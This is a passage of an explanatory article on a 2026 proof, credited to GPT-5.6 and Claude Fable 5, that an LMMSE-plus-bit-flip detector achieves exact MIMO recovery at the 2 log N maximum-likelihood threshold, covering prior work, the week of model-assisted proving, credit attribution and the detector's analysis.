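# How GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 helped prove and check a MIMO detection algorithm

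## The detection problem and what was known before August 2026

In August 2026 Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a University of Wisconsin-Madison professor on leave at Microsoft Research, announced a proof about MIMO detection, a basic task in wireless communication. The proof shows that a fast, long-known algorithm recovers a message without any bit errors at essentially the lowest signal strength where exhaustive search can. *Polynomial-Time MIMO Detection at the Maximum-Likelihood Threshold* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) credits the proofs to the AI models GPT-5.6 from OpenAI and Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic.

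In a multiple-input multiple-output (MIMO) system, several antennas send at once, and each of several receiving antennas picks up a noisy mixture of everything sent. MIMO detection is the receiver's task of working out which bits were sent.

### The channel model and exhaustive search

The version of the problem in the theorem has as many received numbers as transmitted bits, N of each:

$$y = \sqrt{\frac{\rho}{N}}\,Hx + w$$

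Here x is the message, a list of N signs, each +1 or −1. H is the channel, an N × N table of numbers that describes how strongly each transmitted sign reaches each receiver. Its entries are independent draws from the standard normal distribution. The noise w consists of N more independent standard normal draws. The task is to recover x from y, H and ρ.

The square root in front scales the signal part of each received number to have variance ρ. Without it, the variance would be N, because the signal part is a sum of N random contributions of variance one. The noise has variance one, so ρ is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR).

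Why can't the receiver just undo the mixing? One idea is to compare y with each column of H in turn and read off the sign of the match. But the other N − 1 columns leak into the comparison, and in a square random system the leakage is about as large as the wanted signal. Even with no noise at all, this gets roughly 16% of the bits wrong. Another idea is to invert H. That works perfectly without noise and badly with it, because a large square random matrix almost flattens some directions, and inverting it blows up whatever noise lies along them. (The LMMSE estimate, the first step of the algorithm in the 2026 theorem, is a tempered form of this inversion.)

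Maximum-likelihood (ML) detection avoids both troubles by brute force. For every candidate message x, compute the squared misfit

$$f(x) = \left\| y - \sqrt{\frac{\rho}{N}}\,Hx \right\|^2$$

and choose the candidate with the smallest. Because the noise is Gaussian, the message with the smallest misfit is also the one under which the received y is most probable. If all messages are equally likely beforehand, no other detector has a lower chance of error.

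Checking every candidate message is impractical for large N because there are 2^N of them. For N = 100 that is about 1.3 × 10^30, and a machine that checked a billion billion messages per second would need about 40,000 years.

Success here means exact recovery, where the detector gets all N bits right with a failure probability that tends to zero as N grows. This is much stricter than a low bit error rate. A detector that gets 99.9% of a million bits right still makes a thousand mistakes, so it fails this standard. Practical radio links add error-correcting codes, which change the question by tolerating some mistakes at this stage. Papailiopoulos deliberately leaves these codes out.

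### Hard in the worst case, open for random channels

In *Computational complexity of optimum multiuser detection* (1989), Sergio Verdú studied a receiver that decodes many users sharing one channel, which leads to the same least-squares problem. He proved that optimum detection is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm (one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of N) that solved every instance could therefore be used to solve every problem in the class NP in polynomial time, and most computer scientists think no such algorithm exists.

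Verdú's theorem concerns algorithms that must work for every channel matrix H. An NP-hardness proof builds particular matrices that encode another hard problem, but it does not show how common such matrices are. Many matrices are easy. If the columns of H are perpendicular, the misfit splits into N separate terms and the receiver can decide each bit on its own. A random Gaussian matrix lies between that case and Verdú's constructions. Radio fading is not designed to be hard to decode, so the useful question is whether a fast algorithm succeeds with probability close to one for a random H. Verdú's theorem does not settle this average-case question either way.

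### Sphere decoding

The first serious hope was the sphere decoder, a search method dating to Fincke and Pohst in the 1980s. It considers only messages whose predicted signal falls within a chosen radius of y. To search efficiently, the receiver first rotates its coordinates, which preserves all distances and makes H triangular. One equation then involves a single bit, the next involves two, and so on. The decoder follows this order, fixing one bit at a time and keeping a running total of the squared misfit. As soon as the total exceeds the squared radius, it drops every message that shares the bits fixed so far.

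Babak Hassibi and Haris Vikalo began publishing on the average complexity of this search in 2001. The full version, *On the sphere-decoding algorithm I. Expected complexity* (Hassibi and Vikalo, 2005), derives a closed formula for the complexity averaged over channel and noise. They found that this average was polynomial, and "often roughly cubic", over a wide range of SNRs and antenna numbers. They concluded that ML detection, which engineers had thought intractable, could run in real time.

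Joakim Jaldén and Björn Ottersten disagreed with Hassibi and Vikalo about what happens as N grows. In *An exponential lower bound on the expected complexity of sphere decoding* (2004), they granted that the cost is comparable to that of polynomial-time algorithms for problems of moderate size, but called the general claim of polynomial complexity a "misconception". Their journal article, *On the Complexity of Sphere Decoding in Digital Communications* (2005), shows that the expected cost is exponential in N at every fixed SNR. It appeared four issues before Hassibi and Vikalo's article in the same journal volume.

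The signal produced by the true message differs from y by exactly the noise. The N noise terms each have variance one, so their squares sum to about N, and a sphere likely to contain the true message needs a squared radius proportional to N. A partial message with only a few bits fixed accounts for only a few of the N equations, so its running total of squared error rarely gets near the squared radius, even when the bits are wrong. By the time the decoder starts pruning effectively, it has already fixed a number of bits proportional to N, and the number of branches is exponential in N.

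Fixed SNR is not quite the relevant case, since exact recovery needs an SNR that grows slowly with N (the next part explains why). Papailiopoulos works out what the same lower bound gives there:

$$C(N) \ge 2^{N/(4\rho+2)} - 1$$

With ρ = 2 log N (all logarithms here are natural), this bound grows more slowly than an exponential but faster than any polynomial. Both camps could therefore be right. The bound is only about 5 at N = 100, which is no obstacle, but it rises to about 180,000 at N = 1,000 and about 6 × 10^39 at N = 10,000. These are lower bounds, so the true complexity may be higher, but the pattern fits a method that works well at the sizes engineers were simulating and becomes impractical at larger ones.

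Jaldén and Ottersten ruled out only one algorithm, so another fast method might still exist. To say what that method would have to achieve, researchers had to find out when ML detection itself works.

### The SNR that exhaustive search needs

A short calculation gives the answer. Take the true message and flip bit i. Write h_i for the i-th column of H. The misfit changes by

$$f(x^{(i)}) - f(x) = \frac{4\rho}{N}\|h_i\|^2 + 4\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{N}}\,x_i\,h_i^{\mathsf T} w \;\approx\; 4\rho + 4\sqrt{\rho}\,Z,$$

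where Z is a standard normal variable. The approximation holds because a column of N standard normal entries has squared length close to N. Usually the change is positive and the true message fits better. If Z falls below −√ρ, though, the noise has made a wrong message look better than the right one, and ML detection fails. The chance of that, written Q(√ρ), is at most e^(−ρ/2). There are N bits that could go wrong in this way, so the expected number of better-fitting neighbors is at most about N e^(−ρ/2). Setting this equal to one gives ρ = 2 log N.

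The required SNR grows with the length of the message because a longer message has more places for an error to occur. The growth is only logarithmic because the probability of each error falls exponentially as the SNR rises. The required SNR is 13.8 at N = 1,000 and only 27.6 at N = 1,000,000.

Messages with several wrong bits need a separate check, since there are vastly more of them. Hansen, Hassibi and colleagues (2009), in *Near-Optimal Detection in MIMO Systems using Gibbs Sampling*, bounded the chance that a particular message with k wrong bits beats the truth by

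$$\left(1 + \frac{\rho k}{N}\right)^{-N/2}$$

and added this up over all wrong messages. When k is a fixed fraction of N, the number of such messages grows exponentially, but with ρ tending to infinity their total contribution vanishes faster than exponentially. The one-bit errors set the requirement. Their stated condition was an SNR above 2 log N, with only a sketch of the proof for lack of space.

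*Optimized Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Signal Detection in MIMO Systems* (Hassibi, Hansen and colleagues, 2013; journal version 2014) gave a longer treatment and stated the condition more carefully, as 2 log N plus a term that grows without limit, however slowly. The extra term matters for that proof because at exactly 2 log N the one-bit part of the bound stays near one rather than shrinking.

Both papers show that ML detection succeeds above this level, but neither proves that it fails below it, though the one-bit count strongly suggests that it does. Using the exact size of Q(√ρ) instead of the cruder exponential lowers the crossover slightly, to 2 log N − log log N plus a bounded term. For large N this correction is small compared with 2 log N, so researchers call 2 log N the ML threshold "to first order".

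### A random walk that nobody could time

The researchers who found the 2 log N condition needed it for a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) algorithm, in which the detector takes a random walk through the possible messages. The walk starts at any message, then repeatedly picks a random position and resets that bit by tossing a weighted coin. The value that fits y better gets more weight, and a parameter α, called the temperature, controls how much more. After enough steps, the walk visits each message with a frequency proportional to exp(−f(x)/2α²), so it visits the best-fitting message most often.

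Papailiopoulos worked on this problem as a PhD student. In *MCMC methods for integer least-squares problems*, Hassibi, Dimakis and Papailiopoulos (2010) split the running time into the mixing time, which is how long the walk takes to settle into those long-run frequencies, and the time it then needs to hit the best message. Raising the temperature shortens the first but lengthens the second. At a very high temperature, the coin is nearly fair and the walk settles within about N log N steps, but then it wanders almost uniformly among 2^N messages. At a very low temperature, the best message dominates the long-run frequencies, but the walk may take extremely long to reach them.

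They solved the second part by finding a temperature at which, with the SNR above the ML threshold, the walk needs only polynomial time on average to hit the best message once it has settled. They said they could not prove that the mixing time was also polynomial, though simulations suggested it was. They offered a conjecture for SNRs that scale like (log N)^(1+ε), where ε is a small positive number. For large N that is more than any fixed multiple of log N, so even a proof of the conjecture would not have covered SNRs just above 2 log N.

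The obstacle is local minima, which are wrong messages that fit worse than the best one but better than any message one flip away. A low-temperature walk that enters one can stay there for a very long time. Hassibi and colleagues showed that, for a fixed channel, the mixing time grows without bound as the temperature falls if the channel has a local minimum, and the walk stays fast if it has none. They also derived a formula for how often a random channel has local minima in the smallest interesting case, two bits and two receivers, which gives about 15%. Large systems always seemed to have at least one in their simulations, but they had no proof of this.

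Local minima are just as much a concern for one-bit descent, the bit-flipping second step of the algorithm in the 2026 theorem. It accepts only improving flips, so it stops at the first local minimum it reaches. The MCMC papers gave readers a decent reason to doubt that one-bit descent could work all the way down to 2 log N.

Papailiopoulos lists whether the random walk mixes in polynomial time as a question still open in 2026. His theorem avoids the question by using a different algorithm.

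### Box relaxation and the factor of two

The best earlier theorem came from convex optimization. Box relaxation lets each unknown take any value between −1 and 1, instead of only −1 or 1. It minimizes the same squared misfit over this larger set, then rounds each value to the nearer sign. The misfit is bowl-shaped and the box has no gaps, so standard solvers find the minimum in polynomial time, but rounding it may not recover the right message.

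At a fixed SNR it never quite does in a large system: some nonzero fraction of the bits comes out wrong. Hu and Lu (2020), in *The Limiting Poisson Law of Massive MIMO Detection with Box Relaxation*, asked what happens if the noise shrinks as the system grows, and found a sharp transition. Let δ be the number of received values per transmitted bit, so that δ = 1 is the square system. In the notation used here, the transition lies at

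$$\left(\delta - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\rho = 2\log N.$$

The probability of perfect recovery tends to one if the left side exceeds the right by any constant factor, and to zero if it falls short by any constant factor. Close to the transition, the number of wrong bits follows a Poisson distribution, which usually describes counts of rare and nearly independent events. In their simulations, the Poisson distribution was already accurate for 200 bits.

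For a square system the formula gives ρ = 4 log N, twice the ML threshold. Repeating the one-bit calculation for ML detection with δN received values gives δρ = 2 log N, so box relaxation performs as if it had N/2 fewer measurements, which accounts for the factor of two. Roughly speaking, noise pushes about half of the unknowns against the walls of the box and leaves the rest free to move inside it, and each free unknown uses up one measurement's worth of information in fitting noise. With twice as many receivers as bits, the penalty drops from a factor of 2 to a factor of 4/3.

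Because the transition is sharp on both sides, no better analysis of plain box relaxation could have lowered the 4 log N threshold. Closing the gap required a different algorithm.

Papailiopoulos describes Hu and Lu's result as the only earlier theorem he knows of that gives exact recovery in polynomial time at a logarithmic SNR in this model. Researchers had also proved guarantees for semidefinite relaxation, a more elaborate convex method, but none for exact recovery at a logarithmic SNR. Calculations from statistical physics and approximate message passing (AMP) had suggested 2 log N as the natural scale, but there was no accompanying theorem about recovering every bit correctly.

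The gap between 2 log N and 4 log N is 3 decibels for every N, so a transmitter that relied on box relaxation would need twice the power. At N = 100, 2 log N is about 9.2 (9.6 decibels) and 4 log N is about 18.4 (12.7 decibels). Doubling the power matters in a radio system, but it is a much smaller difference than the one between polynomial and exponential time.

The thresholds describe large N and are only approximate at N = 100. At an SNR of 9.2, the estimate N·Q(√ρ) still gives about 0.12 better-fitting neighbors on average, so even ML detection would fail roughly one time in ten.

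### Where the "25 years" come from

Press coverage described the problem as 25 years old. The figure appears in the full headline of *US Professor Uses AI To Solve Wireless Problem That Stumped Researchers*, an item in the University of Wisconsin-Madison's press clippings. It also appears in the headline of *GPT-5.6和Fable联手，解决了一道悬了25年的数学难题*, an August 9, 2026 article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). The QbitAI article starts the story in 2001, the year of Hassibi and Vikalo's first conference paper on the expected complexity of sphere decoding.

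The count is fair for the broad question of whether ML detection on random channels needs exhaustive search, but it is too high for the question that the 2026 theorem answers. Whether a fast algorithm can work at 2 log N could not have been asked before Hansen and colleagues identified that scale in 2009, so the precise problem is about 17 years old. The factor-of-two gap dates only from Hu and Lu's theorem of 2020.

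## One week of work: what each model did and what Papailiopoulos did

Papailiopoulos first tried to solve the detection problem in 2009, as a first-year PhD student. His first paper, written with Hassibi and his adviser, Alexandros Dimakis, applied a random walk to the problem but left the mixing time unproved. In the summer of 2026 he gave the problem to GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. A week later he had a proof that he could check line by line.

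Most of the public information about that week comes from an August 9 article by 量子位 (QbitAI), which retells Papailiopoulos's account. It gives the order of events but no dates, except that the result came the week before the article, so the work was probably done in late July or early August. Papailiopoulos does not appear to have released his prompts, the models' transcripts or the cost of running them. He also does not specify in his paper which version of GPT-5.6 he used.

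### Two proofs by different routes

Each model quickly returned what it presented as a complete proof that a polynomial-time algorithm achieves exact recovery at 2 log N, but the two models chose different algorithms.

GPT-5.6 used approximate message passing (AMP), which repeatedly updates an estimate of all N bits. In each round, the algorithm computes the signal the current estimate would have produced, compares it with the received signal, and uses the difference to improve the estimate. A correction term stops errors in one round from carrying over into the next. This term lets a simple recursion called state evolution predict the average accuracy after each round, provided the channel is large and random.

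Fable 5 started from the LMMSE estimate, rounded each value to the nearer sign, and applied one-bit descent. According to QbitAI, engineers already used this detector, but nobody had rigorously proved that it worked. Local minima, the obstacle in Papailiopoulos's random-walk paper, are less of a problem here because the detector starts flipping from a fairly good guess, so Fable 5's proof only had to rule out local minima near the true message.

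Papailiopoulos chose Fable 5's approach. QbitAI does not explicitly give his reason, but mentions that he had never mastered the analysis of AMP algorithms. He would have had to learn that theory before he could judge GPT-5.6's proof. Fable 5's detector is easier to reason about because every flip lowers the misfit, so the proof mainly has to show where the descent can end.

### The AMP proof that never appeared

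GPT-5.6 gave Papailiopoulos a claimed proof that carries the AMP analysis through at ρ = 2 log N, but he seems never to have published it. A few weeks later, in the September version of his paper, he wrote that he knew of no published argument that does this.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the proof was correct. A valid proof would have had to overcome a limitation of the standard state-evolution theorems, which describe averages. They give the fraction of wrong bits as N grows, with the SNR and the number of rounds held fixed. This fraction is too coarse to distinguish a perfect message from one with a single error.

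There is also very little room for slack. At ρ = 2 log N, state evolution suggests that each bit comes out wrong with probability of about

$$Q(\sqrt{\rho}) \approx \frac{1}{N\sqrt{4\pi \log N}}.$$

Multiplying by N gives the expected number of wrong bits, which is about 0.11 at N = 1,000 and about 0.08 at N = 1,000,000. This total tends to zero, but so slowly that an uncertainty of even 1/N in each bit's error probability would add up to more than the total. A proof that sums the error probabilities bit by bit therefore needs much finer control than the standard theorems give. It also has to work while the SNR grows with N, and possibly while the number of rounds grows too. Papailiopoulos sets out these requirements and thinks recent AMP theory for finite N makes such a proof plausible.

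GPT-5.6 may have met all of them. But Fable 5 also presented its proof as complete, and someone who checked it closely found gaps. The AMP argument therefore doesn't count as a second proof of the theorem.

### Repair, then days of simplification

Papailiopoulos next asked GPT-5.6 to check Fable 5's proof and fix any gaps, and it found and repaired some. QbitAI does not say what the gaps were, so it is hard to tell how much credit each model deserves. GPT-5.6 may have only filled in a few routine estimates that Fable 5 had skipped, or it may have supplied a missing central lemma, which would be a good part of the work.

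Using a different company's model as the critic makes sense because a model may well repeat its own mistake when it rereads its argument, and a model with different training is less likely to make the same one. This is far from guaranteed, since the two models presumably learned from much of the same mathematical literature.

Papailiopoulos could not read the repaired proof. QbitAI describes it as a "wall of symbols" in which variables were defined in terms of other variables, which were defined in terms of still more. It also relied on tools from matrix analysis that he did not understand. He had decided against having a computer check the proof in Lean, so he needed a version he could follow himself.

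That took most of the week. For several days he had the two models repeatedly simplify each other's arguments. They could change anything as long as he could understand the result and the proof still worked at 2 log N.

The condition was stricter than it may sound, because the usual way to simplify a proof in probability is to replace a sharp estimate with a cruder one. Near the true message there is almost no room for that. At ρ = 2 log N, the simple bound N e^(−ρ/2) on the expected number of better-fitting neighbors is already one, and only a slowly shrinking extra factor brings the true figure down to zero. Suppose a simplification loses 1% in the exponent. Then the bound on the total becomes

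$$N \cdot N^{-0.99} = N^{0.01},$$

which grows with N, and the proof works only from about 2.02 log N upward. A cruder shortcut that lost half the exponent would push the requirement to 4 log N. Box relaxation already achieved that in 2020, so the theorem would have had little left to offer.

Elsewhere the models could use much looser bounds. For a message with a large number k of wrong bits, the bound in Papailiopoulos on the chance that noise spoils it is roughly N^(−k/80), while the sharp estimate near the true message is close to N^(−k). The lost factor of 80 in the exponent doesn't affect the threshold, because for large N even this weak bound is small enough to offset the number of ways to choose the k wrong bits.

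It does make the proof uninformative at practical sizes. At the lower end of the range of k where the proof uses this bound, the total drops below one only when

$$\log N > 80\,(1 + 3\log\log N),$$

which means an N of more than 800 digits. The detector may work perfectly well for far smaller N, but this part of the argument does not show it. Papailiopoulos asked for a readable proof with the right threshold, and a proof with good constants would probably have been longer.

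The finished version is much easier to follow than the wall of symbols. It opens with the standard facts it will use, such as Markov's inequality, the union bound and the tail of the normal distribution, grouped under seven headings. A graduate student in the field would recognize most of these facts. Papailiopoulos then introduces each lemma with the question it answers. The proof is still long, at about thirty pages including the lower bound.

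By August 9 the main result was in place. The manuscript that QbitAI describes has the same two-step detector as the September paper, the same running time of order N³ and the same limit of order N log N on the number of flips. It also has both halves of the theorem: recovery at 2 log N and the failure of ML detection slightly below that.

### The footnote and the division of work

Papailiopoulos is the paper's only named author. In a footnote on the first page, he writes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 proved the results and "also drafted the initial manuscript". He says he posed the problem, directed "several rounds of proof simplification", verified all the mathematical arguments and edited the text. He also "takes full responsibility for its content".

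Papailiopoulos credits the models with the proofs, rather than with helping him prove a theorem, and takes responsibility himself, which the models could not do. Such a plain statement of credit is unusual, since mathematicians who use AI often describe it as assistance.

The footnote does not distinguish between the two models' work, so the split in the table below comes from QbitAI. The two accounts are consistent, but both originate with Papailiopoulos, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

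| Step | GPT-5.6 | Claude Fable 5 | Papailiopoulos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posing the problem | Not stated | Not stated | Posed it, according to Papailiopoulos |
| Choosing the algorithm | Proposed AMP, according to QbitAI | Proposed LMMSE rounding and bit flips, according to QbitAI | Chose Fable 5's proposal, according to QbitAI |
| First proof | Returned a claimed proof by AMP, according to QbitAI | Returned a claimed proof with gaps, according to QbitAI | Not stated |
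| Gap repair | Checked and repaired Fable 5's proof, according to QbitAI | Not stated | Gave GPT-5.6 the task, according to QbitAI |
| Simplification | Simplified Fable 5's arguments, according to QbitAI | Simplified GPT-5.6's arguments, according to QbitAI | Directed the rounds, according to Papailiopoulos; insisted on 2 log N, according to QbitAI |
| Drafting | Drafted the manuscript with Fable 5, according to Papailiopoulos | Drafted the manuscript with GPT-5.6, according to Papailiopoulos | Edited it, according to Papailiopoulos |
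| Literature comparison | Not stated | Not stated | Drew on comments from other researchers, according to Papailiopoulos |
| Final check | Not stated | Not stated | Verified every argument, according to Papailiopoulos |

The table leaves out the proof that ML detection fails below the threshold, which is also part of the theorem. The claimed proofs that QbitAI attributes to each model concern recovery at 2 log N. Either model may have added the proof of failure, at any point in the week.

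People other than Papailiopoulos most clearly influenced the September paper's comparison of the theorem with results from several neighboring fields, though he does not say who compiled it. In the acknowledgments, he thanks Christos Thrampoulidis for discussions of box relaxation and related literature. He also credits Andrea Montanari, Florent Krzakala and Lenka Zdeborová, who had commented publicly on the work, with improving his discussion of AMP. He cites a post by Krzakala dated August 9, the day of the QbitAI article, so at least some of the comparison dates from after the week of work.

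### What the headlines got wrong

GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 worked for a week in the summer of 2026 on a proof about a detector much older than either model. The detector is a short piece of linear algebra followed by bit flips, and it involves no language model. Fable 5 chose it as the one to analyze, which was a real contribution. Some of the coverage left the impression that AI had invented a new way to decode wireless signals. Sakthivel (2026), in *US Professor Uses AI to Solve 25-Year-Old Wireless Problem*, a summary of a report by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, confused the proof with the detector by writing that the models could "explore the most promising possibilities" instead of checking every combination of signals.

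According to the same article, the models helped to "meticulously verify" solutions, and the press clipping from the University of Wisconsin-Madison also describes them as developing and verifying possible solutions. This is partly true, since GPT-5.6 checked Fable 5's proof. But Papailiopoulos says in the footnote that he verified the finished proof himself.

The clipping also attributes the news to "researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison", which suggests a team, but Papailiopoulos is the only author, and he did the work while on leave at Microsoft Research. He thanks twelve people by name for help such as early encouragement, reading a draft and historical perspective, but doesn't credit any of them with a step of the proof.

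### Did the models do it on their own?

In First Proof, mathematicians test AI systems on problems from their own unpublished research. A proof counts as autonomous only if the system finds it without a human supplying any mathematical idea.

Posing the problem does not break this rule, because humans also pose the First Proof problems. Papailiopoulos seems to consider his choice of problem a large part of his contribution. According to Sakthivel's paraphrase of his post on X, he said the breakthrough came from asking a question few researchers were still pursuing and recognizing that AI could help with it.

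In one way the task was harder than a First Proof problem. Mathematicians who contribute problems to First Proof have already solved them, so anyone attempting one knows it can be solved. Here nobody knew whether a fast algorithm could succeed at 2 log N, although calculations from statistical physics had made that level a natural target. The models also had to choose the algorithm before proving anything about it.

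The two models chose different detectors, which is the best evidence that they made the choice themselves. If Papailiopoulos had suggested a detector in his prompt, both models would probably have analyzed that one. He was also unlikely to have suggested AMP, because he did not know how to analyze it. This evidence is indirect, and he could have given the two models different hints, but it fits his account that he simply posed the problem.

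His choice between the two proofs is harder to classify. It was not a mathematical idea in the usual sense, but it helped, because picking the more promising of two attempts gives better results than making only one. The same is true of the decision to have one model check the other. In a stricter test, the system would make both decisions itself.

Papailiopoulos's contribution is least clear in the simplification. "Directing" could mean telling a model that a passage was still too hard to follow, which supplies no mathematics, or suggesting a different lemma, which does. He is an expert who had thought about the problem on and off since 2009, so he probably made some mathematical suggestions during several days of reading drafts.

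Whether that matters depends on the repaired proof that he could not read. If it was already correct, the models had proved the theorem before the simplification began, and his later suggestions affected only the presentation. If it still contained errors that disappeared during the simplification, he may have helped make the proof correct. He did not verify that version, and nobody else seems to have either. The models probably supplied all the main ideas, but the public evidence for this is one person's account.

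First Proof had a similar problem and changed its methods. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes the first batch as an informal experiment. The organizers posted ten problems, let anyone work on them for a week, and then released the solutions. They set no rules for how people should use AI and did not grade the answers.

For the second batch, they ran the test themselves on OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three systems that academic teams had built around publicly available models. Experts refereed the solutions for correctness and quality of exposition, according to *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026). The wall of symbols might have done badly on exposition even if every line was right, so the days Papailiopoulos spent simplifying it went toward a quality that the First Proof referees also judged.

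The organizers also released the human and AI solutions, the referee reports, the execution logs, the code and the cost records. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI work in formal mathematics, lists these materials and points out that even a computer-checked proof establishes only the formal result, and that the extent of the human contribution needs separate evidence. Papailiopoulos's footnote is some evidence, but readers cannot check it against a log.

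First Proof also fixes its ten problems in advance, so failures count as well as successes, whereas Papailiopoulos's week became news because it succeeded. He may have given the same models other open problems that they could not solve, and neither his paper nor the press coverage mentions how many he tried.

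## The two-step detector and the accuracy of its first guess

The detector that Claude Fable 5 chose to analyze rounds the LMMSE (linear minimum mean-square-error) estimate to signs and then runs one-bit descent. The proof first shows that rounding gets all but a small fraction of the bits right, and then that the descent corrects the rest.

### The LMMSE estimate

The detector starts by computing

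$$b = \sqrt{\frac{N}{\rho}}\left(H^{\mathsf T}H + \frac{N}{\rho}\,I\right)^{-1}H^{\mathsf T}y,$$

where I is the identity matrix. It then replaces each of the N numbers in b by its sign. An entry of exactly zero becomes +1, though this has probability zero.

Without the term (N/ρ)I, the formula would invert H. Let μ be the strength of the signal relative to the noise along one of the directions in which the channel stretches or squashes messages. Plain inversion multiplies the noise in that direction by 1/√μ, which is very large when μ is near zero. The LMMSE formula multiplies it by √μ/(1+μ), which is never more than 1/2. But it also multiplies the signal by μ/(1+μ), which removes most of the signal in weak directions. If the bits are independent fair coin tosses, no other linear function of y has a smaller mean squared error.

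### The flip rule and the two ways to stop

The second step uses the squared misfit f from the ML problem. For the current message x, the gain of bit i is the amount by which flipping it would lower the misfit:

$$\Delta_i(x) = f(x) - f(x^{(i)}).$$

In each round the detector computes all N gains. If none is at least 1/N, it stops and returns x. Otherwise it flips the bit with the largest gain, taking the lowest-numbered one in a tie.

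The detector also stops after 4N⌈log₂ N⌉ flips and returns its current message. This cap is 2,800 flips at N = 100 and 40,000 at N = 1,000. It limits the running time on very unusual channels, and with probability tending to one the detector finishes before reaching it.

Engineers call this kind of method likelihood ascent search, since lowering the misfit raises the likelihood. Sun (2024), in *The Family of LML Detectors and the Family of LAS Detectors*, traces it back to neural networks for restoring noisy images. The rule of taking the steepest step, "fastest metric descent", also comes from that work. Vardhan, Mohammed and colleagues (2008), in *Large MIMO Detection*, had already combined the search with an MMSE first guess. In their simulations, the detector checked the bits in a fixed order and flipped any bit that lowered the misfit. The steepest-step rule requires checking every bit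 before each flip, but it simplifies the proof because the chosen flip gains at least as much as any other.

### An example with two bits

Take N = 2 and ρ = 2, so that the factor √(ρ/N) is one. Let the rows of H be (2, 1) and (0, 0.5), the message (1, 1) and the noise (0.2, −2.0). The receiver gets

$$y = (3,\ 0.5) + (0.2,\ -2.0) = (3.2,\ -1.5).$$

For the LMMSE estimate it needs

$$H^{\mathsf T}H + I = \begin{pmatrix}5 & 2\\ 2 & 2.25\end{pmatrix},\qquad H^{\mathsf T}y = \begin{pmatrix}6.4\\ 2.45\end{pmatrix}.$$

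The determinant of the matrix is 7.25, and solving the system gives

$$b = \frac{1}{7.25}\begin{pmatrix}2.25\cdot 6.4 - 2\cdot 2.45\\ -2\cdot 6.4 + 5\cdot 2.45\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix}1.31\\ -0.08\end{pmatrix}.$$

This rounds to (1, −1), so the second bit is wrong. With only four possible messages, it is easy to list every misfit:

| Message | Signal without noise | Squared misfit |
|---|---|---|
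| (1, 1) | (3, 0.5) | 4.04 |
| (1, −1) | (1, −0.5) | 5.84 |
| (−1, 1) | (−1, 0.5) | 21.64 |
| (−1, −1) | (−3, −0.5) | 39.44 |

From (1, −1), flipping the first bit would raise the misfit to 39.44, while flipping the second would lower it to 4.04. The gain of 1.80 is above the floor of 1/N = 0.5, so the detector flips the second bit. Either flip from (1, 1) would make the fit worse, so the detector stops with the correct message.

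The linear estimate went wrong because it set the first entry to 1.31, a value that no bit can take. This accounted for too much of the 3.2 at the first receiver and left too little for the second bit. Once the first entry is exactly 1, the first receiver has 1.2 left over, which is fairly good evidence for a +1 in the second position and outweighs the misleading −1.5 at the other receiver. The flips use the fact that every entry is +1 or −1, which the linear formula does not use.

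### Why the linear solve dominates the running time

Forming HᵀH takes on the order of N³ operations, because it has about N² entries and each takes N multiplications. Solving a dense system of N equations by elimination also takes on the order of N³ operations.

The flips would be far more expensive than this if the detector recalculated every misfit from scratch. It avoids that with some bookkeeping. Write a for √(ρ/N), G for HᵀH, and g for Hᵀ(y − aHx). The list g records how well each column of the channel matches the part of y that the current message leaves unexplained. Expanding the square gives every gain directly:

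$$\Delta_j(x) = -4a\,x_j g_j - 4a^2 G_{jj}.$$

When the detector flips bit i from s to −s, it updates g by adding 2as times column i of G. In the two-bit example, g goes from (4.4, 1.7) to (0.4, −0.8), and the formula then gives gains of −17.6 and −1.8, which match the table.

Each flip therefore takes on the order of N operations, including the scan for the largest gain. Even if the detector reached the cap, its flips would take only order N² log N operations, and the total is O(N³). At N = 1,000, 40,000 flips at N operations each come to 40 million operations, while N³ is a billion. Papailiopoulos counts each exact arithmetic operation as one unit and makes no claim about finite-precision arithmetic.

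According to Sun, the search takes order N operations per bit, or N² in total, so the theorem's guarantee allows for an extra factor of log N. Vardhan and colleagues get order N² per bit, the same N³ in total, for their whole detector with an MMSE start. They also tried the first guess that compares y with each column of H, which takes less computation. But its 16% error rate in the square system does not shrink as N grows, and the proof requires an error rate that tends to zero. This guess would save little computation overall anyway, because the flips still need G.

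### From wrong signs to squared error

How many bits does the first guess get wrong? Counting sign errors directly is awkward, so the proof counts something larger and easier to calculate. If the true bit is +1 and the detector rounds to −1, then b_j was below zero, at a distance of at least one from the truth. The same holds with the signs reversed. Every wrong bit therefore contributes at least one to the squared error, and

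$$\text{number of wrong bits} \le \|b - x\|^2,$$

where x is now the true message. In the two-bit example there is one wrong bit and the squared error is about 1.25. Correct bits contribute too (0.10 of the 1.25 here), which makes the count an overestimate.

The squared error has a neat average. Define the matrix

$$B = \left(I + \frac{\rho}{N}H^{\mathsf T}H\right)^{-1}.$$

Substituting the channel model into the formula for b gives

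$$b - x = -Bx + \sqrt{\frac{\rho}{N}}\,BH^{\mathsf T}w.$$

The first part is the signal lost to shrinking, and the second is the noise that gets through. The noise has mean zero, so the cross term disappears on average. Averaging over the noise with the channel held fixed leaves

$$x^{\mathsf T}B^2x + \operatorname{tr}(B) - \operatorname{tr}(B^2),$$

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

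The first term still depends on the message. In the two-bit example the formula gives about 0.45 for the message (1, 1) and 1.55 for (1, −1), so this particular channel treats one message much better than the other. Over random channels the difference averages out. Reversing the sign of a column of H has the same effect as reversing the corresponding bit, and a Gaussian column is just as likely as its negative. Averaging over all these sign reversals cancels the off-diagonal entries of B² and turns the first term into tr(B²). (Papailiopoulos gets the same result from the channel's symmetry under all rotations.) The two copies of tr(B²) then cancel, and for every message

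$$\mathbb{E}\,\|b - x\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\operatorname{tr}(B).$$

The two averages in the example, 0.45 and 1.55, have a mean of 1, which is the trace of B for that channel.

This identity removes the message and the noise from the problem, leaving a question about the channel alone. A direction adds almost nothing to the trace if the signal is much stronger than the noise, and almost one if the noise dominates, so the trace is roughly the number of directions in which the noise dominates. Raising ρ strengthens the signal in every direction and can only lower the trace, so it is enough to bound the trace at ρ = 2 log N.

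### Removing one row at a time

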